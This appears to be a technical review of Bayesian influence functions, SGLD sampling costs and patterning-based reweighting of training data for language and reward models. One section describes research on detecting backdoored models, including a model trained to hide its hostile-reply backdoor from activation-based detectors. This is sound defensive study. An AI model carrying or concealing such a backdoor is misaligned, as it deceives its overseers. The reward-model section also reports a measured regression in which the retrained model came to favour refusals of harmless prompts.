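The BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC and well below the simple dot product. This was its best result from a wide search of settings, and the LDS depended heavily on those settings, unlike in the image model. Choosing the best of many noisy scores biases the result upwards, so the real gap is probably somewhat larger. Someone with a new language model couldn't run this search in practice, because it requires the retrained models that influence scores are meant to make unnecessary.

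Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice rather than to a flaw in the BIF's definition. They argue that nobody yet understands how β, γ and the step size interact in language models, and they expect better samplers to close the gap.

### Which explanation fits?

Noise in the LDS can't explain the gap, because the three methods were scored on the same retrained models and retraining noise shrinks all their scores by about the same factor. If the ratio for GPT-2 applied here, removing this noise would raise the BIF's score to about 0.13 and EK-FAC's to about 0.26, so the BIF would still score half as high.

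The choice of sampled weights is a more plausible explanation for the gap. In this test, the sampler moved only the attention weights, while fine-tuning changed every weight. Attention accounts for only about 3% of Pythia-14M's parameters, because the model is so small that token embeddings make up most of it. The BIF therefore can't measure any influence that passes through changes to the feed-forward blocks or embeddings. Kreer and colleagues mention no such restriction for the image classifier, where the BIF did well. They could test this explanation with little compute by measuring gradient similarity on the attention weights alone. If its score also fell to about 0.11, the restriction would account for the gap.

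The retraining setup probably limits all three methods. One pass over a random half of the data, 2,048 sequences in batches of 256, takes only eight optimizer steps. At a learning rate of 0.00003, AdamW can move a weight by only about 0.0002 in those steps. With γ = 50,000, the sampler's draws spread to 0.0045 in flat directions, about 20 times as far.

Neither the classical nor the Bayesian theory describes such a short run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. They prove that differentiating through a sufficiently long training run gives classical influence functions. They also derive these functions by assuming that trained weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with loss, as it does in the localized posterior.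 A model trained for eight steps meets neither condition. Its weights have moved roughly along the sum of the gradients, after the optimizer's rescaling, which may be why gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC.

Following the optimizer's actual path can greatly improve predictions. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and tested four methods on 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through every training step, had an LDS of 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the path with a few segments, scored 0.387, and EK-FAC scored 0.257. TrackStar, which compresses gradients to handle very large datasets, scored 0.184. They didn't test the BIF.

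The gap between posterior sampling and real training is large, but it can't by itself explain why the BIF did worse than EK-FAC, because EK-FAC also ignores the optimizer's path. Given this gap, even a perfectly estimated BIF may predict short fine-tuning runs poorly, so a better sampler may not be enough.

Sampling noise is the easiest part of the paper's explanation to quantify. The run used four chains of 300 draws with a step size of 0.000002. With the plain update, these draws are about as informative as 60 independent ones for losses that vary along flat directions, so a correlation near zero has an error of about 0.13. Random errors in the scores reduce the LDS just as retraining noise does, and would halve it if their variance were three times that of the true scores. This would happen if the true correlations varied between training sequences with a standard deviation of about 0.07,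 which is plausible for ordinary Wikipedia articles.

In that case, four times as many draws should raise the LDS from 0.110 to about 0.17. The published search kept the number of draws fixed, so it doesn't test this prediction. The image experiment is a reason to doubt it, because its four chains of 100 draws were equivalent to only about 20 independent draws by the same calculation and still matched EK-FAC. But photographs of the same class may have much stronger correlations, which are easier to detect.

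Vary and colleagues offer a way to measure this effect without a much longer run. They use the disagreement between two independent sets of scores to forecast the LDS that averaging many sets would give. In most of their tests, which used older attribution methods, forecasts from two sets were within 0.008 of the measured value. Applied to two independent sampling runs, the same calculation would show how much of the BIF's shortfall comes from noise. It wouldn't detect an error that both runs share, such as a poor choice of γ.

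### The same idea with fine-tuned models

Covariances between losses can predict the effects of retraining even when the models aren't sampled with SGLD. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead makes many slightly different copies of a model by fine-tuning each on a random subset of the data with randomly perturbed gradients. It then uses the covariance of two examples' losses across the copies as the influence score. In the quadratic approximation, this covariance also gives the classical influence function.

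On CIFAR-10, the method's LDS was comparable to EK-FAC's. Using correlations instead of covariances made little difference (0.130 against 0.124). The score rose quickly with the number of copies and levelled off at about 0.16. According to the fitted curve, 27 copies are enough to reach 90% of that level.

Pan and colleagues also ran retraining tests on much larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, removed between 500 and 3,000 of the highest-scoring ones, and retrained. Accuracy on the test problems fell further than when they removed the examples chosen by LoGra, another method that compresses gradients. With Llama-3.1-8B and instruction-following data, their method was slightly behind LoGra after they removed 5,000 examples and clearly ahead after they removed more. They didn't compare it with EK-FAC at this size.

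These results support the claim that the covariance idea is sound and that the difficulty is in sampling the models. They don't validate SGLD, because fine-tuned copies move in the directions that training moves a model, whereas SGLD samples spread mostly along directions that have little effect on the loss.

### Pythia-2.8B

Kreer and colleagues ran no retraining test on Pythia-2.8B, the largest model for which they report influence scores, because it would have taken too much computation. For that model, they instead rely on whether the scores make sense to a reader. Scores for single tokens often do, as in the earlier example of words and their translations.

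Rankings of whole training examples were harder to interpret. Kreer and colleagues ranked 400 training sequences by their influence on a passage in which an AI assistant describes its objective as helping people. Neither the BIF's top three sequences nor EK-FAC's were obviously related to the passage. The BIF's top three mostly reflected shared tokens, such as full stops, or similar ones, such as "service" and "services". Kreer and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small for more abstract connections, and the 400 sequences may not include a relevant one.

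Token overlap can also inflate scores. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) leaves out pairs of identical tokens when it averages influence over groups, because their covariances may be spuriously high. Even an interpretable correlation shows only that two losses respond similarly to random changes in the weights, not that removing one example from training would change the loss on the other.

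Retraining experiments on larger models test estimates other than Bayesian influence scores. *Patterning in Practice* retrains reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters using susceptibilities, which a later section covers.

### Detecting anomalous inputs

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) applies the BIF to a task that needs no retraining, detecting when a model produces an output through an unusual internal mechanism. It tests this on backdoored models, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input.

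The method starts with a set of trusted inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. For each new input, it treats the model's own output as the correct answer and records the loss on that answar along an SGLD chain. It then correlates these losses with those on the trusted inputs. A low average correlation suggests that the new input relies on different parts of the network.

On 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor attack, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged a defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. The rating runs from 0 to 1 and combines the drop in successful attacks with any loss of accuracy on normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave the highest rating, both for their own method and the other methods that flag inputs.

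They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a hostile reply when a trigger appeared. The BIF method scored a random triggered input as more anomalous than a random normal one with probability between 0.98 and 1.00. For a trigger that depended on the user's profession, this probability was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four detectors based on internal activations. When they trained a model to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the BIF method still separated triggered from normal inputs perfectly.

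All triggered inputs in these language tests produced the same fixed reply, which probably made them easier to separate. A further test removed this advantage by using a language model that answered only "True" or "False" for two named characters. The model was trained to judge sums correctly for one character and by a false rule for the other. Given trusted examples from the first character only, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs at once identified the second character's examples perfectly.

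This is good evidence that loss correlations are informative in models with up to 8 billion parameters. But the task only requires average correlations to differ between two groups of inputs, which is much easier than ranking individual training examples by the effect of removing them.

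## What does sampling cost as models grow?

Each estimate takes compute for the gradient steps that move the chain and the forward passes that record the losses at each draw. Researchers also have to test sampler settings before the main run, and they may repeat the run to check whether the estimate is stable.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A gradient step also needs a backward pass, which brings the total to about six.

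LLC estimates take little compute because they can reuse the losses the sampler already computes for its gradients. For Pythia models with a billion weights or more, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used four chains of 100 steps each. Pythia's training took 143,000 steps, so one estimate would take less than 0.3% of the compute used to train the model, even at the full training batch size.

Susceptibilities and influence scores take far more compute, because each draw requires a forward pass over every example the researcher wants to score. Component susceptibilities also multiply the number of gradient steps, because each component needs its own chains, and Gordon and colleagues measured 32 components.

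### Cost formulas for the BIF and EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues compare how the computational requirements of the BIF and EK-FAC grow. In the table, d is the number of weights, n the number of training examples, q the number of queries and N the number of draws. N_fit is the number of examples used to fit EK-FAC's approximation to the curvature, and d_in and d_out are the input and output widths of a layer.

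| | BIF | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fit | none | N_fit · d + sum over layers of (d_in³ + d_out³) |
| Time to score | N · (n + q) · d | n · q · d |
| Extra memory | N · (n + q) | sum over layers of (d_in² + d_out²) |

The BIF needs extra memory to store the recorded losses. When there are more draws than examples, it takes less memory to update a running covariance matrix, which has (n + q)² entries.

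Kreer and colleagues conclude that EK-FAC is better when one fit serves many queries, and that the BIF is better for a few queries or for scores between individual tokens. But the formulas leave out constant factors, which make the number of training examples matter more than the number of queries. With 2,000 draws, the BIF needs about 600,000·d operations to score one 150-token training sequence. Once fitted, EK-FAC needs about 900·d operations to compute the sequence's gradient and 2·d to compare it with each query, if memory can hold the query gradients. With a few dozen queries, EK-FAC therefore needs about 1/600 as many operations as the BIF to score each additional training sequence.

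### The Pythia benchmark

Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models of increasing size, using four A100 GPUs. They scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries, with every sequence cut or padded to 150 tokens. The BIF used four chains of 500 draws. For the largest models, up to 2.8 billion weights, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. On the image classifier with 2 million weights, where fitting EK-FAC is quick, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

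The BIF's cost at 2.8 billion weights is easy to work out.

| Part of the run | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes: 418 sequences at each of 2,000 draws | 125 million | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gradient steps: 2,000 batches of 32 sequences | 10 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | 135 million | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ |

At 40% of their peak speed, four A100s would finish this in about half an hour.

The BIF's hundredfold advantage over EK-FAC depends heavily on how Kreer and colleagues ran EK-FAC. They fitted it on a million examples, and if these were also 150 tokens long, the forward and backward passes would take about three times as many operations as the BIF's entire run. The rest of the gap probably comes from building the curvature factors and from moving parts of the computation to the CPU. Without that move, EK-FAC ran out of GPU memory. The fitted factors for the largest model took 41 GiB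 of disk space. Fitting on fewer examples or using GPUs with more memory would narrow the gap.

The BIF also benefited from the small number of training sequences. With about 50,000 sequences instead of 400, the BIF would have taken a hundred times as long, while EK-FAC's running time would have hardly changed.

The BIF works best for scoring pairs of individual tokens. The benchmark's sequences contain 162 million pairs of training and query tokens, and the BIF computes all their scores from the same recorded losses. Comparing gradients for every pair would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, as many as the BIF's whole run, not counting the operations needed to compute a separate gradient for each token.

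The benchmark measured speed but not accuracy, and it left out calibration. Kreer and colleagues also used different settings for their main token-level examples for Pythia-2.8B (nβ = 2,000 and γ = 7,000 instead of 30 and 300) and took 2.5 times as many draws.

A comparison at equal accuracy might give quite different results. With the benchmark's step size of 0.000005 and the plain update, its 2,000 draws are about as informative as five independent draws for losses that vary along flat directions. If preconditioning made the steps ten times larger, the 2,000 draws would be about as informative as 17 independent ones. Longer chains would be more informative but would take more time to run.

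### A 9-billion-parameter reward model

*Patterning in Practice* gives the only full compute figure for a model this large. Scoring 74,508 preference pairs took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. The run used four chains of 100 draws, with 30 steps between draws and 16 pairs in each batch.

Nearly all of this computation went into recording losses. Each draw required forward passes on about 157,000 responses, including two from each pair and about 8,000 from the benchmark that defines the observables. If the responses are all of similar length, the gradient steps account for only about 2% of the operations.

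The sampling run used about 140 times as many operations as the reward model's training, which was a single pass over the same pairs. This was feasible because the preference dataset is small. Each choice of target then requires its own retraining, but that takes little compute by comparison.

### Calibration and repeat runs

Kreer and colleagues warn that calibration sweeps can take more time than the main run. They found that EK-FAC worked well with its default settings, so it needed no comparable sweep.

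The compute needed for calibration depends on how one judges the settings. The usual method, inspecting loss plots, requires only gradient steps. For the reward model, trying 25 settings this way would add less than half the compute of the main run. But when no setting gave stable chains, Hitchcock and colleagues increased the number of steps and the batch size, which makes the main run take more compute too.

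Judging settings by how well the scores predict the results of retraining is a better test, but it takes much more compute because it requires retraining many models.

Repeating the full run on the reward model would take another 2,000 GPU-hours. A smaller check could run new chains but record losses on just the benchmark and 1,000 of the training pairs. This would take about 8% of the original computation, or 160 GPU-hours, and would show how noisy the individual scores are. *Patterning in Practice* doesn't report such a check.

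### Scoring a whole training corpus

Ideally, a developer steering a model through its training data would score every document. A forward pass takes a third as much compute as a training step on the same tokens, so recording the loss on every document at 2,000 draws takes about as much compute as 670 training passes over the corpus. Large language models usually see most of their data only once or a few times, so no developer could afford this for a frontier model.

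Successive draws are so similar that many of the forward passes are wasted, so recording fewer draws helps. One could run the chain for thousands of steps between recordings, since gradient steps take almost no compute next to a pass over the corpus. With 100 independent draws, the compute falls to 33 training passes, which is still far more than training the model takes, and a correlation near zero has a standard error of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.03 would take about 1,000 draws and 330 training passes.

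Developers would therefore have to score a sample of the corpus. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, and its developer uses 1% of the training computation for scoring. That is enough to score 150 million tokens, or 0.0015% of the corpus, at 2,000 draws, and 3 billion tokens at 100 draws.

A sample this small can be enough to reweight broad categories of data. *Patterning in Practice* notes that the susceptibility for a whole distribution is the average of the susceptibilities of its examples. To estimate the effect of adding more legal text, for example, one could score a few hundred legal documents instead of all of them. But sampling would probably miss rare documents with large effects. If one document in a million matters and documents average 1,000 tokens, a sample of 150 million tokens has only a 14% chance of containing one.

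The alternative is to compute the scores on a smaller model. If that model had a hundredth of the weights, scoring the whole corpus at 2,000 draws would take as much compute as about seven of the large model's training passes, and at 100 draws about a third of one. This works only if the scores carry over to the large model. *Patterning in Practice* reports some success reusing weights from the 9-billion-parameter model on one with 27 billion, but that model is only three times as large.

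### Does a larger model need more draws?

In a review of its research in 2024, Timaeus claimed that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior. It also claimed that the number of draws needed grows much more slowly than the number of weights, so that a few hundred draws from a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even in large models. The review describes both claims as findings from experience and gives no measurements for either.

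The first claim is plausible if it means only that the computation will fit on the hardware. For each weight, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD must store the current value, the original value, the gradient and a running average of squared gradients. The Adam optimizer also stores four numbers per weight during training. Timaeus says that sampling needs more memory than training, but that splitting the work across GPUs in the usual ways makes this manageable.

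Timaeus planned to scale to models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. The largest applications that Ji and colleagues list in their 2026 paper are the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Their own experiments on Pythia-1B show that running the sampler is easier than getting useful draws from it.

Later papers did use similar numbers of draws for very different model sizes.

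| Study | Weights | Estimate | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 3 million | token susceptibilities | 400 |
| Gordon and colleagues | 14 million | token susceptibilities | 400 |
| Kreer and colleagues | 2.8 billion | token influence scores | 5,000 |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | 6.9 billion | LLC | 400 |
| *Patterning in Practice* | 9 billion | pair susceptibilities | 400 |

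These numbers show how much sampling researchers chose to do or had the compute for, which may not be enough. None of these papers reports a proper test, which would increase the number of draws at several model sizes to find where the estimates stop changing.

Theory gives good reason to expect the claim to hold for LLC estimates. In a quadratic bowl with a weak pull, nβ times the rise in loss has mean λ and standard deviation √λ across draws. A single draw therefore has a relative error of 10% when λ is 100 and 1% when λ is 10,000. A model with a larger coefficient needs fewer independent draws for the same relative error, because each draw averages over more directions.

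This averaging doesn't help with covariances. The error in an estimated correlation depends on the number of independent draws and not directly on the number of weights, so a larger model doesn't automatically need more draws. But if correlations between examples are weaker in larger models, the number needed rises quickly, because detecting a correlation half as large takes four times as many draws. The number of pairs searched matters less. Going from a million pairs to a billion requires only about 1.6 times as many draws to keep the expected number of false positives the same.

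The number of draws also doesn't show how far the chain moves between them. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a step size ten times smaller for the 6.9-billion-parameter model than for Pythia-1B, but the same number of steps, so successive draws from the larger model are more alike unless preconditioning compensates. In the reward model, the 400 draws are equivalent to about 30 independent ones for losses that vary along flat directions, or about 260 if preconditioning enlarges the steps as much as its settings allow. Nobody has published a systematic answer to the practical question of how many steps a chain needs to produce an independent draw in a larger model.

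### Storing gradients instead

Gradient-based methods can already cover a full pretraining corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data, about 160 billion tokens. TrackStar computes each passage's gradient once, compresses it to 65,536 numbers by random projection, and stores the result. To answer a query, it compares the query's compressed gradient with all the stored ones.

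Computing the gradients takes about as much compute as one training pass, while the BIF at 2,000 draws takes as much as 670. Each new query then takes about as many operations as running the model on 3,000 tokens. But the index of compressed gradients takes up 87 TB, and at the same rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need about 5,400 TB. A company that trains frontier models could probably provide that storage more easily than the compute for hundreds of extra training passes.

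The BIF would need less storage for the same corpus, about 3 TB for 2,000 losses per passage. Later queries could also reuse those losses if someone saved the sampled weights or could reproduce the chains exactly. The obstacle for the BIF is the time needed to compute the losses.

Compression loses some information. Chang and colleagues found that results had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers per passage for their smaller models but were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model. Memory limits kept them from using more.

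TrackStar was tested by taking one extra training step separately on each of the ten top-ranked passages for a factual query and measuring how much the probability of the target answer rose. The average increase was 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword search. Passages found by a plain dot product of compressed gradients gave an increase of only 0.04, mostly because that method favoured long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. This test is much weaker than retraining from scratch, but it used a far larger model and corpus than any retraining test of the BIF.

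Steering doesn't require the index if the developer chooses the observables in advance. *Patterning in Practice* used at most 15 of them. A developer could compute 15 query gradients, then make a single pass over the training data, comparing each example's gradient with them before discarding it. The BIF's extra compute on a whole corpus would be justified only if its scores were considerably more accurate than gradient scores, but they were less accurate in the one language-model retraining test that compared the two.

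## Has choosing training data by these estimates worked, and would it work for frontier models?

Patterning is a method for deciding how much each training example should count, so that retraining changes a model in a chosen way. It uses susceptibilities estimated with SGLD. Researchers have used it to influence which algorithm a small transformer learns and to reduce a style bias in reward models with up to 27 billion parameters.

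### From a target to training weights

The method has four steps.

1. Use the sampler to estimate the susceptibility matrix χ, which has a row for each observable and a column for each training example.
2. Choose a target dμ, a list of the desired changes in the observables.
3. Compute s = χ†dμ, where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ. Example j then gets the weight ρ_j = 1 + αs_j, where α is a strength that the user tunes.
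4. Retrain the model, multiplying the loss on example j by ρ_j.

There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different sets of weights would produce the same change to first order. The pseudo-inverse picks the set with the smallest sum of squared changes. If no row of χ is a combination of the others, the formula is

s = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ.

Suppose one observable has susceptibilities of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 to three examples. The target is a rise of 0.14, leaving out the factor of β that links weights to responses. The squares of the susceptibilities also add up to 0.14, so s is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). With α = 1, the training weights are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8.

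With several observables, singular value decomposition splits χ into modes. Each mode links a pattern of examples to a pattern of observables with strength σ. The pseudo-inverse divides the target's share in each mode by σ, so any share in a weak mode requires large changes to the training weights. If part of the target lies outside the span of the modes, reweighting the available data cannot achieve that part, to first order.

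### How the inverse amplifies errors

Dividing by a small, uncertain number can cause large errors. Elliott and Murfet point out that an error of δ in a mode's strength σ produces an error of about δ/σ² in its inverse. They recommend ridge regularization, which replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a small constant (not the learning coefficient).

In the table, the true response is 0.1 and the target is a change of 1. The actual effect is the change in weights multiplied by the true response.

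| Estimated response | Change in weights, plain inverse | Actual effect | Change in weights, ridge with λ = 0.01 | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

With the plain inverse, an estimate of 0.05 makes the intervention twice as strong as intended, and an estimate of 0.15 makes it a third weaker than intended. Ridge regularization makes the intervention too weak in all three cases, but by similar amounts, so the user can compensate by raising α.

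Tuning α also corrects the error of the plain inverse when there is a single observable, because the error rescales every weight equally, but it can't do so when there are several modes. Suppose two modes have true strengths of 1 and 0.1, and the sampler estimates the first correctly but the second as 0.05. Weights chosen to change both modes equally would then change the second twice as much as the first, whatever the value of α.

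### The first tests, on small transformers

George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced the method in *Patterning*. Their first experiment used the two-layer language model in which Baker and colleagues had found the induction heads. The pattern that separated those heads from the others also picks out tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models from scratch with each multiplier.

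With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier than usual, and models often had three of them instead of one or two. The theory predicts these results, but a search for repeated sequences could probably have found many of the same tokens without a sampler, and *Patterning* does not report a comparison with such a search. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

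The second experiment is more interesting because it was less obvious which data to choose. Small transformers were trained to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as ")(". A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned, because a model that only counts gets them wrong.

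When two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, so Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. They computed susceptibilities for 1,024 strings in three models that checked nesting and three that mostly counted, then looked at the strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups.

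Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. Wang and Murfet wrote rules to generate more of each kind and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted shift | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
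|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | towards counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and in the first, all 100 models learned to count. But the second dataset did not work for the predicted reason. It was meant to raise the learning coefficient of the counting solution, but the estimated coefficients fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order theory to describe.

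Wang and Murfet also interpreted the extreme examples themselves and designed new data around them, choosing a type of string they could describe over another that scored about as high. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can use the highest and lowest scores to find useful kinds of data, but it doesn't test a full set of weights from the pseudo-inverse.

### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

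*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) does test one. Wang and Murfet wrote it with Elizabeth Donoway at Resolution, which Irving describes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* as a new alignment research organisation he helped launch.

A reward model scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses with one marked as better, then use its scores to train a language model. Reward models often learn to prefer long or heavily formatted responses, because the response marked as better is more often the longer one.

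RM-Bench measures this bias with 1,327 prompts. Each comes with better and worse responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The better response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the worse response in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. A model whose scores depend only on content should do about equally well on all three.

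The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on the 74,508 pairs and used its losses on the three types of comparison as observables. Their target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. They chose this target and a strength of α = 250 after trying several of each. The resulting weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56.

About 5.3% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the better and worse labels and used the weight's absolute value. This isn't equivalent to using a negative weight, because swapping the labels multiplies the intended gradient by e^f, where f is how much higher the model scores the better response. For a pair that the model gets right with 95% confidence, the gradient is about 19 times as large as intended.

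They then retrained the model with five random seeds. They also tried a second target with 15 observables, one for each of the three types of comparison in each of five domains. The table gives accuracy in percent. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Weighted, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
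| Weighted, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 ± 1.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 ± 1.4. The gap between the two shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. Accuracy fell slightly on Normal comparisons, where style gives no clue, so the model did not get better at judging content. Its accuracy on Hard is still only a little above the 50% that guessing would give.

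The gain varied greatly between domains. Accuracy on Hard rose by 36.0 points for chat and 13.7 for mathematics, but by only 0.3 ± 1.3 for code.

SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard, though with a different reward model from the one used with patterning. Collecting better data has worked far better than either method. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs scores 86.5% on Hard. Patterning can still be useful when developers can't collect more data, and they could also combine it with curation.

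### A safety regression and its cause

As a side effect, the three-observable target lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons in one domain of RM-Bench. The prompts in this domain sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The better response answers the question and the worse one refuses.

The researchers searched the training data for similar pairs and found 2,112 in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% had swapped labels, so the model learned much less from the reweighted data about when a refusal is wrong. Length explains about 60% of the reduction in weight, since other pairs with a similar difference in length had an average weight of 0.56.

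They then reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained. The fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on Hard stayed at 14.6 points. This class of pairs, which makes up less than 3% of the data, had therefore caused about two-thirds of the fall. The 15-observable target limited the fall to 1.7 points without manual correction, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

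This is good evidence that the weights are interpretable. Each weight belongs to a particular pair of responses, so researchers can read the pairs, form an explanation and test it. The result is weaker evidence that the susceptibilities are accurate, because giving these pairs less weight for any other reason would probably have done similar harm.

This outcome also more or less matched the target, which was a higher loss on Easy comparisons in general, including the harmless but alarming prompts. The sampler seems to have found data that would raise that loss. The mistake was in how the target was specified, so a more accurate sampler would not have prevented it.

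### Reusing the weights on other models

The researchers used the same weights, computed on Gemma 2 9B, to train three other models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Hard, 3 observables | Hard, 15 observables | RewardBench 2, 3 observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 ± 1.0 | +8.3 ± 1.5 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 ± 1.2 | +10.2 ± 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 ± 0.8 | +6.7 ± 0.6 | −2.2 |
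| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 ± 1.6 | +1.9 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the one that produced them, so they probably don't depend on a quirk of that checkpoint. This doesn't show that the sampler measured the checkpoint's posterior correctly, since any sensible way of giving less weight to style-biased pairs might also work across models.

The weak result for Llama is harder to explain. Llama 3.1 8B started with a similar bias, scoring 86.2% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard. The bias isn't unusually hard to remove either, since SteerRM gained 9.2 points on a reward model built from the same base. The weights therefore seem to depend partly on the model family, so a developer couldn't count on an open model to choose data for a different model.

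### Missing controls

The sampling run used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. This γ pulls chains back more strongly than the γ = 300 used in the Pythia runs, so they are less likely to leave the local region. But *Patterning in Practice* reports only one choice of sampler settings and no repeat run. The five seeds varied only the retraining, so the error of ±1.2 points does not include variation from the sampler.

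The published settings also list no burn-in. Under the published update rule, weights in flat directions would need about 300 steps, roughly the first tenth of each chain, to approach their full spread. Drift during this period could add false correlations.

The researchers did try one alternative that takes little compute, based only on the difference in length between the two responses. It raised Hard by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4, which is clearly worse than patterning. They say they ran it only once and did not tune it. It was also a much stronger intervention, since its formula assigns weights from 3.4 down to −1.5 to pairs within one standard deviation of the average length difference, while most patterning weights were between 0.4 and 1.5.

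A weaker length rule might do much better. If the effects shrank in proportion, a length rule that matched the 12.2-point gain from patterning with the same seed would lower Easy by 16.8 points and RewardBench 2 by 3.8, compared with 13.6 and 1.5 for patterning. Patterning's lead would be too small to rule out that a tuned length rule could match it. The effects may well not be proportional, so someone would need to test this.

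*Patterning in Practice* reports no comparison with gradient similarity, EK-FAC or random weights. The missing comparison with gradient similarity matters most because, with γ/nβ at 167, the pull may be strong enough for gradient similarity to produce nearly the same matrix with about 1/140 of the computation. Gradient similarity had already beaten the Bayesian influence function in the Pythia-14M retraining test.

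Scores that take less compute have had mixed results on reward models. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. It compared gradient similarity with classical influence functions restricted to the small set of fine-tuned weights.

Gradient similarity was better than influence functions at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked highest reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked highest left accuracy at about 56%. For harmful pairs, gradient similarity did no better than random removal. Removing the 10% that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Patterning requires knowing both which pairs help and which harm, so neither score is an obvious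 replacement.

### What the success supports

A reweighting can work even if most individual scores are poor. Suppose there is one observable, and the true susceptibilities have variance v across the training pairs. The sampler adds an independent error with variance e to each one. For a fixed spread of weights, the reweighting then achieves a fraction

√(v/(v + e))

of the effect that perfect scores would give. If the errors are as large as the true differences, the fraction is 71%. If their variance is 99 times larger, it is 10%. That would make the ranking of individual pairs almost useless, but with 74,508 pairs it would still be about 27 times the typical effect of random weights.

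In practice, the scores are computed from the same draws, so similar examples tend to have similar errors, and averaging within a category doesn't remove them. The success suggests that these errors were not large enough to reverse the overall direction.

The appendix of *Patterning in Practice* contains a useful check of the average susceptibilities for one category of training data, OffsetBias, a set of 8,304 pairs that other researchers built to counteract style bias. Giving these pairs more weight should raise the loss on Easy and lower the loss on Hard. The susceptibilities have the expected signs in every domain except code, where they imply that both losses would fall.

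The exception may come from an estimation error. A susceptibility compares an example with the average example, so every row of the matrix should average zero over the training set. The row averages actually range from −0.027 to +0.013, because the sampler used mini-batches to estimate the average loss. This error is sizable compared with the largest average for OffsetBias, which is −0.076. Subtracting the row averages gives the expected signs in all five domains.

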